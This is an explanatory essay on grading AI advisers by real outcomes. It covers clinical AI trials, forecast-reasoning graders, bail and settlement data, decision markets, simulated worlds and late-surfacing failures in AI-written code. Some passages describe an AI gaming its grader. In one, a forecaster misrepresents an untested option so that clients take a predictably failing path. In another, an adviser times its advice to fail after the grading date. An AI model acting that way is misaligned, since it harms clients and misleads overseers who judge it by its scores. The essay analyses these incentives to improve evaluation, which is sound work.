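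The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, unexpectedly needed emergency or higher-level care, or suffered harm, for example from a missed diagnosis. Research assistants phoned the patients after three and 14 days. Two members of the panel then judged each reported event without knowing which group the patient was in.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%), so the raw odds of failure were about 8% higher with AI. After adjustment, the odds were 23% lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77), but the 95% interval of 0.55 to 1.08 includes 1, which would mean no difference.

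The two figures point in opposite directions because the adjusted one accounts for clinic and clinician. Agweyu and colleagues randomised clinicians, and the two groups were unevenly spread across the 16 clinics. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other, while the Pipeline clinic had 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at clinics like Zimmerman, perhaps because their patients are sicker, the AI group's raw rate will look worse even if the AI helps at every clinic. Similarly, Dana had a worse overall record than Eli despite being the better legal adviser, because most of her cases were hard.

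Agweyu and colleagues don't give the raw failure rates for each clinic, so we can't check this explanation directly. It fits their finding that the estimates favoured the AI in 14 of the 16 clinics, although each clinic's estimate was very uncertain.

The adjusted figure is the better one to use, and it comes from the trial's main analysis. But it doesn't establish that the AI prevented treatment failures, because Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the effect was between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

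### Reviewers who had met the patients

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) compared people who had only read about a patient with people who had also examined the patient. At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, community health workers saw 660 patients and wrote a care plan for each. A language model commented on the plan, and the health worker could then revise it. Nobody carried out either plan. A physician examined and treated the patient instead, and later graded the original and revised plans without being told which was which.

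After getting the AI's advice, the health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, and they said in 95% of cases that the AI had helped them give better care. But among the 450 patients in the main comparison, the physicians found errors in 64% of the original plans, and AI assistance lowered that share by only 0.9 percentage points (95% interval from a fall of 4.0 to a rise of 2.2).

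Three academic physicians also reviewed the plans for 59 of the patients, and two of them read each case. They had the treating physician's notes and the test results but had never met the patients. The table compares their ratings with the treating physicians' ratings for the same patients, with approximate 95% intervals.

| Effect of AI assistance, in percentage points | Academic reviewers | Physicians who saw the patients |
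|---|---|---|
| Plans with any error | −15.8 (−24 to −7) | −3.6 (−13 to 6) |
| Plans with a risk of long-term harm | −8.4 (−13 to −3) | −6.5 (−14 to 1) |
| How much more often the revised plan was judged less harmful than the original | 25.4 (12 to 38) | −7.1 (−30 to 16) |

The academic reviewers clearly preferred the revised plans, while the treating physicians did not. But the intervals overlap a lot in the first two rows, and the two groups nearly agree about long-term harm. The 59 patients weren't typical, because Abaluck and colleagues chose them for having a treating physician who had considered the original plan very harmful or had seen a large difference between the two plans.

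The researchers checked the AI's advice against laboratory tests, which didn't depend on anybody's opinion. They offered tests for malaria, urinary tract infections and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, then looked at which tests the health workers would have ordered. After the AI's advice, the health workers dropped 30 malaria tests that would have been negative and one that would have been positive. They added 27 anaemia tests, only one of which was positive. That is 4%, compared with 11% among everyone the researchers screened for anaemia, so the AI was poor at picking out the right patients to test. The advice didn't significantly increase the share of patients who would have received the right treatment for the three conditions.

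Blinding was imperfect in this study, as the treating physicians correctly guessed which plan was AI-assisted somewhat more often than expected by chance. They also tended to prefer the plan they believed was AI-assisted, but correcting for their guesses hardly changed the results. The physicians judged whichever plan they read first a little more harshly, which is a good reason to randomise the order.

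### Why the reviews looked better than the outcomes

The rarity of treatment failure is enough to explain why the Kenyan trial found no significant result. Suppose the reviewers in the 2025 study were right that there were 13% fewer treatment errors, and that this led to 13% fewer treatment failures. The failure rate would fall from 2.0% to about 1.7%. A trial would need about 130,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, by the usual formula and with the Kenyan trial's own allowance for similarities between patients of the same clinician. Agweyu and colleagues had planned for a much larger effect, a fall from 2% to 1%. Their result is therefore compatible with both the benefit that the reviewers saw and no benefit.

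Many of the patients would have recovered whatever the clinician did. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's authors, says in the University of Birmingham announcement that much of primary care deals with conditions that get better by themselves, so even much better reasoning may barely change the results. Two weeks is also too short to see some benefits. In Nigeria, the academic reviewers preferred the revised plans mainly for patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom better treatment might prevent a stroke many years later.

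But rare outcomes can't explain why the two groups of physicians in Nigeria disagreed about the same plans. The academic reviewers, who had more training, may have understood the long-term risks better. Or the treating physicians may have known things that weren't in the notes. They may have thought, for example, that a patient who had come about something else wouldn't take blood pressure pills for long.

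Missing facts are a particular problem for reviews of AI advice, because the AI and the reviewer often read the same notes. If a health worker doesn't ask about a symptom, the AI's advice won't take it into account, and the reviewer may approve the advice for the same reason. Abaluck and colleagues tested the effect on the AI by giving it the treating physician's description of the patient instead of the health worker's. Its advice on laboratory tests moved closer to the physician's decisions, but its advice on prescriptions hardly changed. So missing facts probably account for some of the AI's poor advice, but not most of it.

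Reviewers may also reward well-written notes. Korom and colleagues found the largest improvement in the medical history, where a reviewer can't tell whether a clinician never asked a question or asked it and didn't write down the answer. Penda also coached the clinicians in the AI group to write their notes during the visit, so the tool could comment in time. That coaching alone could have made the notes more complete.

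In the later trial, narrower checks of what clinicians did were less favourable to AI than the overall ratings. Among patients with a fever, 42% in the AI group got the right decision about antibiotics, compared with 46% in the other group. Clinicians with AI were also no more likely to diagnose high blood pressure or start treating it. These comparisons are too imprecise to rule out a benefit, but they don't show the improvement the panel saw in the notes.

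Good writing can't be the whole explanation, though. Abaluck and colleagues had GPT-5 judge the harm in the Nigerian plans from the written record, and its ratings showed only a small and statistically insignificant benefit from AI assistance. Judging the plans without meeting the patients therefore doesn't necessarily favor the revised ones.

The Kenyan reviews probably detected some real improvement in care and some that was only in the written records. Nobody has separated the two. Researchers could test this directly by checking whether treatment fails more often after visits that reviewers rated badly. Agweyu and colleagues plan to release the ratings and outcomes for the 2,000 reviewed visits, but at a failure rate of 2%, only about 40 would be failures. If half the visits were rated well and half badly, researchers could reliably detect a link only if treatment failed more than twice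 as often in the badly rated half.

Until someone establishes that link, a reviewer's rating is an early indicator, like the extra heartbeats in the heart drug trial. The rating may well predict how patients will do, but an AI tool that improves it won't necessarily improve their health. A company that uses litigators to grade its legal AI has the same problem, because they may reward a memo for looking like a good lawyer's work.

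### Reviewing the reasoning behind a forecast

The reviewers can also be AI systems. Chi and colleagues built WorldReasoner to grade the reasons for a forecast as well as the probability. The forecaster, an AI agent, answers backtest questions with a probability and its sources. In some versions of the test, it also draws a diagram of the events it expects to lead to the outcome.

A second AI system, with access to the outcome, then reads the later news and draws its own diagram, which must include more than ten dated events and use at least 20 articles. The second system also estimates how strongly each event affected the outcome, and the five highest-scoring events become the key events. The forecaster's reasoning score is the share of key events that also appear in the forecaster's diagram, with a similar description and a date within a week. The forecaster's evidence score is the share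 of its sources that the second system also used.

Correct forecasts had only slightly better reasoning scores than incorrect ones. When agents could search the news and had to draw a diagram, correct forecasts included 10.8% of the key events and incorrect ones 8.0%. The gap in evidence scores was larger, at 62.6% against 48.0%, but it almost disappeared when agents searched without drawing a diagram, so neither score reliably shows that a forecast is right. Requiring the diagram also seems to have lowered accuracy, which was 64.4% with it and 68.8% without.

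The reviewing system makes many mistakes of its own. Chi and colleagues had people check 492 of the events in its diagrams, and the checkers accepted only 68%. They found factual errors in 23%, such as a wrong date or a source that didn't support the event, and a few events were made up. They couldn't verify the rest.

Even without those mistakes, reviewers would judge a forecast by what happened rather than by what the forecaster could have known. Suppose our company lost its lawsuit because its main witness changed their story in 2029. A reviewer who knew the verdict would treat this as a key event and deduct points from an AI whose 2027 memo didn't include it. The AI would get no credit for correctly warning about a risk that didn't materialise, and could even lose points for a sound argument that the court happened to reject.

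A fairer version would count only facts available on the forecast date, and a reviewer who didn't know the outcome would decide which of them were important. If the reviewer is a language model, its training data would have to end before the event, or the data might include the outcome.

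## The outcome of the advice not taken

Events only show the results of the option somebody picks. Experts can decide that refusing $400,000 was reasonable, but they can't see the counterfactual, which is what would have happened if the company had followed different advice.

People sometimes know the outcome of advice they didn't take. Our company refused a settlement for a fixed sum, so after the verdict it can work out how much better off it would have been if it had accepted. If it had settled, there would have been no verdict to compare with the settlement.

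### Good scores for useless advice

A grader can score a conditional forecast if someone takes the action it mentions, and void it otherwise. But forecasts of the form "if you do A, B will probably follow" can repeatedly come true even if A doesn't cause B.

Alexander imagines someone asking in 2025 whether the economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 elections. The answer could be yes just because a bad economy in 2026 turns voters against a Republican president and then lasts into 2027. The forecast would be accurate, but nobody could learn from it whether voting for the Democrats hurts the economy.

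A proper score can even favor the misleading forecast. Suppose half of all companies that sue have strong cases and win 90% of the time, while the other half have weak cases and win 30%. Hiring an expert witness makes no difference to the result, but 75% of companies with strong cases hire one, compared with 25% of those with weak cases. The companies then win

with an expert: 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 30% = 75%

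without an expert: 0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 30% = 45%.

One AI can't tell strong cases from weak ones, and gives companies a 75% chance with an expert and 45% without. It is perfectly calibrated, with an average Brier score of 0.2175. Another AI correctly predicts that the expert makes no difference and gives every company 60%, but gets a worse score of 0.24. A company that chose its adviser by Brier score would pick the first AI and might pay for a useless expert.

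The problem disappears if the AI knows how strong each case is. It can then forecast 90% or 30%, with or without an expert, and its Brier score improves to 0.15. Forecasting researchers who spoke to Alexander suggest extending this by asking for forecasts under many combinations of circumstances, changing only the action within each. Ten yes-or-no circumstances give 1,024 combinations, too many for people but feasible for an AI. At least one company tries something similar, but Alexander knows of no studies of how well it works. The forecasts would still be misleading if the forecaster left out a circumstance that mattered.

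### Defendants who stayed in jail

Advice is hard to grade when earlier decisions determine which outcomes anyone sees. In bail cases, for example, the court finds out whether a defendant comes back for trial only if the judge releases that person beforehand. Lakkaraju and colleagues named this *The Selective Labels Problem* in 2017, using "label" to mean a recorded outcome.

Suppose judges release 700 of 1,000 defendants, and 105 of those (15%) miss their court date. An algorithm would also have released 700, but only 550 of them are people the judges released. Of those 550, 60 missed court. The other 150 were in jail, so anywhere from none to all of them might have missed court if released. The algorithm's failure rate could be from 60/700 to 210/700, or 9% to 30%, so it's impossible to tell from these records whether it is lower than the judges' 15%.

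*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) uses small loans to explain why the problem is lopsided. If loan officers approved a loan that the AI would have refused, the lender can check whether the borrower repaid. If they refused a loan that the AI would have approved, there is no repayment to check. Bad loans cost the lender money and show up in its records, while wrongly refused loans mostly hurt the applicants and go unrecorded. An adviser graded only on bad loans would therefore look better the more refusals it recommended.

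A grader can try to fill in the missing outcomes, for example by assuming that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar criminal records. But a judge may have jailed someone because of something that happened in the courtroom and isn't in any database. According to *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026), all the methods for filling in such outcomes depend on assumptions that nobody can verify.

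Randomly choosing which cases come with an AI recommendation solves part of the problem. Say judges release 700 of the 1,000 defendants in each group. Without the AI, 105 of the released defendants miss court, and with it, 95 do. Nobody knows how many people in each group would have missed court if judges had released everyone, but random assignment makes the number about the same in both. If it is 250, judges jailed 145 such people without the AI and 155 with it. If it is 300, they jailed 195 and 205. The difference is 10 either way, so the grader doesn't need to know what the jailed defendants would have done to measure whether the AI improved the judges' decisions.

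*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael and Greiner, 2024) describes this method and applies it to a trial of risk scores. The scores did not improve the accuracy of judges' decisions about cash bail, which is money a defendant must pay to be released.

The method can't give an exact grade to an AI acting alone, because nobody carries out its decisions. D'Amour explains that the trial can still narrow the range of possible grades, sometimes enough to show which decision maker is better. Ben-Michael and Greiner found that replacing the judge with the risk score or with a large language model would have made decisions worse.

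### Comparing refused offers with verdicts

Refused settlement offers are a rare case in which the results of both choices, settling and going to trial, are on record. *Let's Not Make a Deal* (Kiser, Asher and McShane, 2008) compared the last offers with the final awards in 2,054 California civil cases that a legal newsletter reported between November 2002 and December 2005. About a fifth of the state's litigation lawyers took part in these cases.

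Kiser and colleagues counted a decision error whenever one side refused an offer and then got a result no better than the offer. The average cost below covers only cases with an error.

| | Share of cases with an error | Average cost of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiffs (the side that sues) | 61.2% | $43,100 |
| Defendants | 24.3% | $1,140,000 |

In the remaining 14.5% of cases, the award fell between the two sides' final positions, so neither side made an error by this definition. Studies of cases from 1985–86 and 1990–91 had found similar error rates.

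Most plaintiffs would have done better to accept the defendant's offer, but refusing was more profitable on average because a minority won very large awards. Across all the cases, defendants had offered an average of about $112,000 and plaintiffs won an average of about $536,000. Defendants also gained on average by refusing the plaintiffs' final demands, which averaged about $667,000. An error rate measures only how often refusing turned out worse, not how much was gained when it turned out better, so it isn't enough to show that most plaintiffs got bad advice.

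These averages leave out most of the cost of going to trial. The consultancy Fulcrum Inquiry (2009) points out that the study excludes legal fees unless they were part of the award, because data on them were generally unavailable. A plaintiff who refuses $400,000, spends $100,000 on a trial and wins $450,000 is $50,000 worse off than if they had settled, but the study does not count the refusal as an error.

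The study also doesn't show what would have happened if either side had kept bargaining. The offer was $112,000 and the demand was $667,000, and both sides might have preferred a settlement somewhere in that wide range to a trial.

The type of case and other circumstances predicted errors better than the lawyer's experience or law school did. Plaintiffs erred in 81% of medical malpractice cases but 44% of contract cases. Comparing legal advisers by their raw error rates would therefore be as misleading as comparing Dana and Eli by their overall records.

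Offers under California's Section 998 show how studying only cases that went to trial can mislead. A party that refuses a formal offer under this rule and then does worse at trial may have to pay some of the other side's costs. Plaintiffs erred in 83% of cases in which only the defendant had made such an offer, compared with 61% when neither side had. Kiser and colleagues ask whether the rule encourages people to gamble. It may, but defendants might also make formal offers mainly when they expect to win, and the plaintiffs who sensibly accepted one are missing from the data.

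Most lawsuits end without a trial, and Kiser and colleagues acknowledge that their results may explain nothing about those that settle. We can see some rejected offers that people should have accepted, but no settlements that they should have refused. A legal AI trained on these data would learn only from mistaken refusals, so it would probably recommend settling too often.

### Proving what competent advice would have achieved

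Courts have to estimate counterfactuals when clients sue their lawyers. In US law, a client generally has to prove both that the lawyer was careless and that competent advice would have led to a better result.

*Settlement Malpractice* describes several ways settlement advice can go wrong. A lawyer may relay an offer a week late, tell the other side that a deal is acceptable before asking the client, or recommend settling for far less than similar cases usually bring. But a client who proves such a mistake still has to show that it affected the outcome.

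If a careless lawyer had told our company to refuse a $400,000 settlement, the loss would be fairly easy to calculate. The company would have to show that a competent lawyer would have recommended settling and that it would have followed that advice. It could then claim the $400,000 plus the $100,000 it spent on the trial.

It is much harder to prove that accepting an offer was a mistake. Suppose a careless lawyer persuades the company to accept $200,000, and the company later claims that it would have won $1 million at trial. The court hearing the malpractice claim then has to decide how that trial would have ended, which lawyers call a case within a case.

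Courts usually ask whether the client would more likely than not have done better. If the company's chance of winning was 45%, the trial was worth $350,000 on average, so the careless advice cost it $150,000. But the company would probably have lost at trial, so it may recover nothing unless it can show that the supplier would have offered more. If the chance was 55%, the court may treat victory as certain. A court has to end the dispute, but a grader who copied this rule would treat small differences between advisers as large ones.

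An AI adviser makes one part of the comparison easier. D'Amour notes that an AI can be tested on past cases in a way that a person can't, since a person deciding the same case again would remember it. The company could give its original file to ten other AI systems and see how many would have recommended the settlement. The court would then know what other advice was available, but not how the trial would have ended.

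### Forecasts that change their own outcome

So far, the forecast has only described the future. But people act on forecasts, and what they do can make the forecast wrong.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simple version of a problem from the Covid-19 pandemic. Suppose that policy makers order social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a large outbreak is above 50%, and that distancing always prevents the outbreak, which otherwise always happens. A forecast of 90% then leads to no outbreak and a forecast of 10% leads to one, so no probability the forecaster could publish would be correct.

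Forecasting the outcome under each policy solves this problem. For example, the forecast "There will be a large outbreak without distancing and none with it" is true whichever policy the government chooses.

This only works if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the action it mentions. If the forecast frightens people into staying at home, there may be no outbreak even without official distancing. Similarly, our AI may give the company a 70% chance of winning if it refuses the settlement. If the supplier hears this and hires better lawyers, the company's chance may fall, even though the company refused the settlement as the forecast assumed.

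Conditional forecasts also create a problem, because a forecaster can influence which forecast gets scored. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) describes this as a new way for forecasts to affect what happens.

Suppose the company can sue for breach of contract, with a 60% chance of winning, or for fraud, with a 5% chance. If the AI is honest, the company sues for breach of contract, and the AI's forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If the AI instead says that the contract claim is hopeless, the company sues for fraud and will almost certainly lose. The AI's forecast of 5% then has an expected score of 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, which is much better because lower Brier scores are better. Nobody tests what the AI said about the contract claim. A model trained on such scores could learn to steer clients towards predictable failures.

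### Decision markets

In 1999 Robin Hanson proposed using prediction markets to make decisions. A decision market has a separate market for each available action, where traders forecast what will happen if the decision maker takes that action. The decision maker then picks the action with the best forecast and cancels the markets for the others.

*Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) shows how traders can manipulate decision markets. A manager wants to hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The current market forecasts are 60% for developer A and 80% for developer B. An expert agrees about B but believes A's chance is 70%. The markets pay experts for improving on the previous forecast.

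An honest expert would raise the forecast for A to 70%. But the manager would still hire B, so the market for A would be void and the expert would earn nothing. The expert can make money by also claiming that B's chance is only 65%, so that the manager hires A. The expert is then rewarded for correcting A's forecast, and nobody finds out that the expert lied about B, because B was never hired.

Chen and colleagues remove the incentive to lie by giving every action some chance and dividing the score by that chance. Suppose the manager hires the favorite with a probability of 95% and the other developer with a probability of 5%. If A is not the favorite, the expert's expected reward for the forecast about A is

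0.05 × (score / 0.05) = score.

The two 5% figures cancel, so the expert can't gain by changing which developer is the favorite. The table shows the expert's expected reward, measured as an improvement in Brier score.

| | Honest: A 70%, B 80% | Lying: A 70%, B 65% |
|---|---|---|
| Manager always hires the favorite | 0 | +0.01 |
| Other developer has a 5% chance | +0.01 | −0.0125 |

Under the second rule, the expert loses 0.15² = 0.0225 on average by lying about B, more than the 0.01 gained for being right about A.

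Chen and colleagues prove that no scoring method can always make honesty the expert's single best strategy if some action has no chance of being chosen. The decision maker never observes what that action would have led to, so the expert can lie about it without lowering their score.

Keeping the expert honest requires rare but large gains and losses, though. Suppose the manager pays $10,000 for each point of improvement in Brier score, so the honest expert expects to earn $100. If the manager hires A, the improvement is 0.4² − 0.3² = 0.07 if A finishes on time and 0.6² − 0.7² = −0.13 if A is late. Multiplying by $10,000 and dividing by 0.05, the chance that the manager hires A, gives a gain of $14,000 or a loss of $26,000. The expert therefore has a 95% chance of earning nothing, a 3.5% chance of earning $14,000 and a 1.5% chance of losing $26,000.

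This makes it hard to tell a good forecaster from a lucky one. The standard deviation is about 0.41, while the average improvement is 0.01. The grader would need about 6,500 such decisions to distinguish the expert's improvement from zero, by the formula we used to compare two forecasters. If the manager always hired A, the grader would need about 320.

The manager also has to hire the worse developer one time in twenty. In our lawsuit example, refusing the settlement was worth $200,000 more on average than accepting it. If 100 companies in the same position used the 5% rule, about five would settle anyway, at a total expected cost of $1 million.

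Lowering the chance to 1% reduces that cost to $200,000 but makes the expert's possible gain and loss five times as large, at $70,000 and $130,000. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) describes the same trade-off. The payments can grow without limit as the chance approaches zero.

Experts may also doubt that the manager will follow the lottery. Chen and colleagues call the promise to sometimes hire a slower developer "simply not credible". If experts expect the manager to ignore the lottery and hire the favorite, they will have a reason to lie again. The method probably suits small, frequent decisions best, where a bad choice does little harm.

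### Asking for a recommendation instead

*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows that a client who only needs to know what to do can avoid the lottery by asking one expert to recommend an action and tying the expert's reward to the result.

Suppose the company pays its adviser 1% of what it ends up with and charges the adviser 1% of any loss. An adviser who believes the chance is 70% expects $6,000 if the company refuses the settlement and $4,000 if it accepts. If the adviser believed the chance was 40%, the expected pay from refusing would be only $3,000, so the adviser would recommend the settlement. In both cases, the adviser does best by recommending what is best for the company on average, though a risk-averse adviser may still prefer the certain $4,000.

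But this payment gives the adviser no reason to report the probability accurately. An adviser who says 70% earns the same as one who says 99% if both recommend a trial. Boeken and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, adding a suitably scaled accuracy score to the share of the result can also reward honest forecasts.

Some outcomes don't depend on what the client chooses, which makes grading much easier. For example, interest rates will move the same way whether or not a family follows an AI's advice to take a fixed-rate mortgage, so a grader can later calculate what the fixed-rate and adjustable-rate mortgages would each have cost. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) points out that a grader can score a recommendation against such an outcome even if the client ignored the advice. It also lists several other fixes, including scoring forecasters against each other so that one forecaster's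 gain is another's loss.

### Replaying a simulated world

A computer simulation can show what happens under every option. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) used simulations to test 24 language models on questions that can't be settled by real-world outcomes. Like ForecastBench, the project comes from the Forecasting Research Institute.

The researchers run a simulated world, save it at a certain point and write a report on its state and history. A model makes forecasts from the report. The researchers then continue the saved world 1,000 times with different random events. If a city burns down in 300 of the 1,000 runs, the true probability is about 30%.

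The replays remove most of the luck from the score. They give an estimate of the true probability q, so the researchers can count only (f − q)², the part of the expected Brier score that depends on the forecast f, which they call the excess score.

The researchers use the strategy game Freeciv to ask conditional questions. Five computer-controlled civilizations compete, and the model forecasts what will happen after turn 60. The researchers then reveal one later event and ask the question again. They find the right answer by looking only at the replays in which that event happened.

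After learning the new fact, the models had an average excess score of 0.119, equivalent to being about 34 percentage points off. A simple method that ignores the fact and uses how often the event happened in other games scored 0.064, and no model beat it. Where the fact mattered noticeably, the models changed their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time, but often by the wrong amount. On average, learning the fact didn't improve their scores.

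Much of the error existed before the models learned the new fact. A forecaster who knew the true probability beforehand and ignored the new fact would have scored 0.015. So the result may reflect how badly the models forecast Freeciv more than how they handle an "if".

The Freeciv questions also test only conditional forecasting, because the revealed fact need not cause the event. For causal questions, the researchers used Starsim, a program that simulates epidemics. They created four populations of 5,000 people and asked how many would catch a disease over the next 20 or 40 days. They asked again, supposing that 25%, 50% or 90% of people got a vaccine that cut the chance of infection per exposure by 95%. Because they could replay the same epidemic with and without the vaccine, they knew the vaccine's effect.

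The models did better here. All 23 that answered every vaccine question beat a forecast that ignored the vaccine, and more capable models generally did better. Their forecasts clearly accounted for vaccination reducing infections. But when there was no vaccine, only seven of the 24 beat a standard set of epidemic equations. Those equations used only the information in the report, so it contained enough for a good forecast, which most models failed to produce.

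These scores probably understate what the models can do. The researchers asked for the lowest available reasoning setting, so most models had little chance to think before answering. The models also saw only a short report, while the replays started from the complete saved world. And 24 vaccine questions about four populations are too few to support strong conclusions about causal forecasting in general.

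We also don't know how well simulated results carry over to real events. Models that did well in the simulations tended to do well on FutureEval, with a correlation of 0.90, but the correlation with ForecastBench was only 0.37. Much of the agreement may just reflect that more capable models are better at most things. After the researchers adjusted for general capability, neither correlation was clearly different from zero.

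Lee and colleagues did find one mistake that models made in both settings, which was underestimating how high outcomes could go. They asked models for a number that the outcome should exceed at most 25% of the time. In Freeciv, outcomes 150 turns ahead exceeded it 56% of the time. In forecasts of historical US measles data 20 weeks ahead, case counts exceeded it 82% of the time. Simulations can therefore reveal some real weaknesses, but the measles questions weren't conditional, so this result doesn't show whether skill at conditional or causal questions transfers from simulations to the real world.

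Alexander thinks the gaps between ordinary, conditional and causal forecasting may be similar in games and in the real world, even though the real world is harder to forecast. The researchers Alexander interviewed believed AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, and they are working on a better test.

Lee and colleagues suggest training models on fresh simulated worlds, which provide answers immediately and never run out. Nobody has tested whether this would improve forecasts of real events. For our company, the first obstacle is the lack of a reliable trial simulator. A developer could ask a language model to play the judge 1,000 times, but the simulator may share the adviser's mistakes, as with simulated hindsight.

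## Advice whose failures surface late

A simulation can run to its end in minutes, but anyone who grades real advice has to stop tracking outcomes at some point. Failures after that don't affect the grade, so advice that goes wrong slowly looks better than it is.

Suppose a legal AI helps companies write contracts with their suppliers, and its developer is choosing between two versions. Version A makes both sides settle every difficult point before they sign. This causes quarrels, and 10% of the deals collapse, on average three months after the advice. Version B covers the difficult points with vague wording that both sides happily sign, but 40% of its contracts end in a dispute, on average ten years after the advice.

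If a share p of the advice eventually fails, after an exponentially distributed lag with mean m, the share that has failed by time T is

p(1 − e^(−T/m)).

"Exponentially distributed" means that flawed advice that hasn't failed yet is as likely to fail next month as it was in its first month. After one year, the failure rates are

A: 10% × (1 − e^(−1/0.25)) = 9.8%

B: 40% × (1 − e^(−1/10)) = 3.8%.

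| Evaluation window | Failures seen, version A | Failures seen, version B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 1 year | 9.8% | 3.8% |
| 3 years | 10.0% | 10.4% |
| 10 years | 10.0% | 25.3% |
| No limit | 10% | 40% |

The ranking reverses only after 10 × ln(4/3) ≈ 2.9 years. If 20% of B's contracts failed instead of 40%, B would look better than A for even longer, 6.9 years.

Adding clients doesn't help. With 1,000 clients for each version, the gap after one year is more than five standard errors, so the developer would be very confident in the wrong answer.

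### Slow failures without bad intentions

A developer who honestly picks the version with fewer failures in the first year will pick B, even if nobody wants failures that surface late.

Training can do the same thing gradually. Suppose a model starts by writing half its contracts in each style, and each round of training changes each style's share in proportion to its first-year success rate. That rate is 96.2% for vague contracts and 90.2% for careful ones, so the odds of vague wording rise by about 6.7% per round. After 50 rounds, the model writes 96% of its contracts the vague way. The developer sees the first-year failure rate fall from 6.8% to 4.0%, but not that the share of contracts that will eventually fail has risen from 25% to 39%. Hindsight feedback can go wrong in the same way unless the simulation runs long enough for the user to experience the outcomes, which Liang and colleagues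 assume it does.

An AI adviser can also deliberately give advice whose failures will surface after the grading date. A business AI graded on a client's profits after 12 months, for example, can recommend a loan with the first repayment in month 13. Keeping the date secret from the AI, or choosing it at random for each client, makes this harder. But advice that fails slowly would still score better on average than advice that fails quickly.

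### Code that passes today's tests

The window model is an argument about incentives. The closest measurements for AI come from software, where tests can grade code within minutes but people may have to maintain it for years. Programmers use the term "technical debt" for the extra work that a quick solution creates later.

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an AI coding tool, with 1,380 similar projects that didn't. The adopters wrote far more code at first, but the gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from automated code checkers rose by 30% and code complexity by 42%, and these increases lasted. A company that tried the tool for two months would have seen all of the extra output but little of the lasting harm to code quality.

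The extra warnings came mostly from having more code. After accounting for project size, He and colleagues found no significant effect on warnings and a 9% increase in complexity. That added complexity probably doesn't explain the whole slowdown, since they estimate that complexity would have had to increase about threefold to cancel the gain in speed. Some of the slowdown may have come from developers who stopped using Cursor.

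Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, tracked 464,900 problems that AI tools had introduced into public software projects. Of these, 22.7% remained in the latest version of the projects, including 21.3% of problems less than three months old and 22.8% of those more than nine months old. This suggests that developers fix most problems early and leave the rest, although the older problems also came from older tools.

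Most of the faults were minor ones that make code harder to read or change, and the AI tools removed slightly more of those than they added. But the tools added about 1.5 times as many security problems as they fixed. Some faults stay hidden until somebody runs the part of the program that contains them. In Firecrawl, a popular web tool, an AI agent's change referred to a variable that didn't exist, and a maintainer fixed the error 42 days later.

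However, *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) examined 3,238 commits (saved changes to code) and found that AI-written files received significantly less maintenance than human-written ones. People did about 83% of that maintenance. Less maintenance could mean that the code was good or that nobody was using it.

Experiments can separate the quality of the code from the difficulty of the next task. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) deleted working functions from software projects, had AI agents rewrite them, and kept only the rewrites that passed all the existing tests. Agents then had to make a further change, starting from either the AI's version or the original human one.

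The agents did worse on the AI's code in 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 13.1 percentage points, and better in three. Standard measures of complexity mostly didn't explain the difference. The clearest clues were subtle changes in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors. A developer who used complexity to predict how hard the code would be to maintain would have missed these changes.

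Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, gave agents three tasks in a row on the same project. On the later tasks, agents succeeded 5.6 percentage points less often when they built on their own earlier work than on the human developers' work. But most of the agents' earlier work already failed some hidden tests for earlier tasks. When it passed them all, and the next task wasn't already solved, the agents did 2.7 points better on their own code (95% interval from −0.5 to 6.1).

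The two experiments therefore gave conflicting results for AI code that passes its tests. One possible reason is the size of the changes. The largest drop Patel and colleagues found was on a benchmark with long edits across several files, while the typical human change in the other experiment was 17 lines, and short changes leave less room for subtle faults.

The result from Pan and colleagues is encouraging for graders because much of the damage existed as soon as the agent finished its work, so more thorough tests would have found it without waiting.

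None of these studies followed code for close to ten years, and none tested whether training models on quick checks makes their code worse in the long run. *Faster Code, Deeper Debt?* (2026), a review of the field, describes the long-term effects of AI coding tools on technical debt as not well enough understood. So it is fairly well established that AI-written code can cause problems that surface late, but not that short evaluation windows are the reason.

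### Looking skilled by selling insurance

Finance has a much longer history of advisers whose failures surface late. In 2010 the economists Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed how a fund manager with no skill can imitate a skilled one by selling insurance against rare disasters.

Suppose the chance of a market crash is 10% each year, and buyers pay a fair price of 10 cents for every dollar of insurance against it. A manager with $100 million of investors' money can sell $111.1 million of insurance for $11.1 million. The fund then gains 11.1% in a year without a crash, but pays out everything it has if there is one.

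On average, investors gain nothing even before fees, because 0.9 × $111.1 million is $100 million. But the manager has a 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% chance of five good years in a row, after which the fund will have grown by 69%. A 20% share of that profit would give the manager about $14 million.

The manager in this example receives no pay for five years and still expects to earn about $8 million despite having no skill. A clawback, which makes people return pay they have already received, would help only if the crash came before the clawback period ended. Even then, the manager would only be back at zero. The imitation would be unprofitable only if the manager had to lose about $20 million of their own money after a crash, and an honest manager could refuse those terms because a crash might also happen through bad luck.

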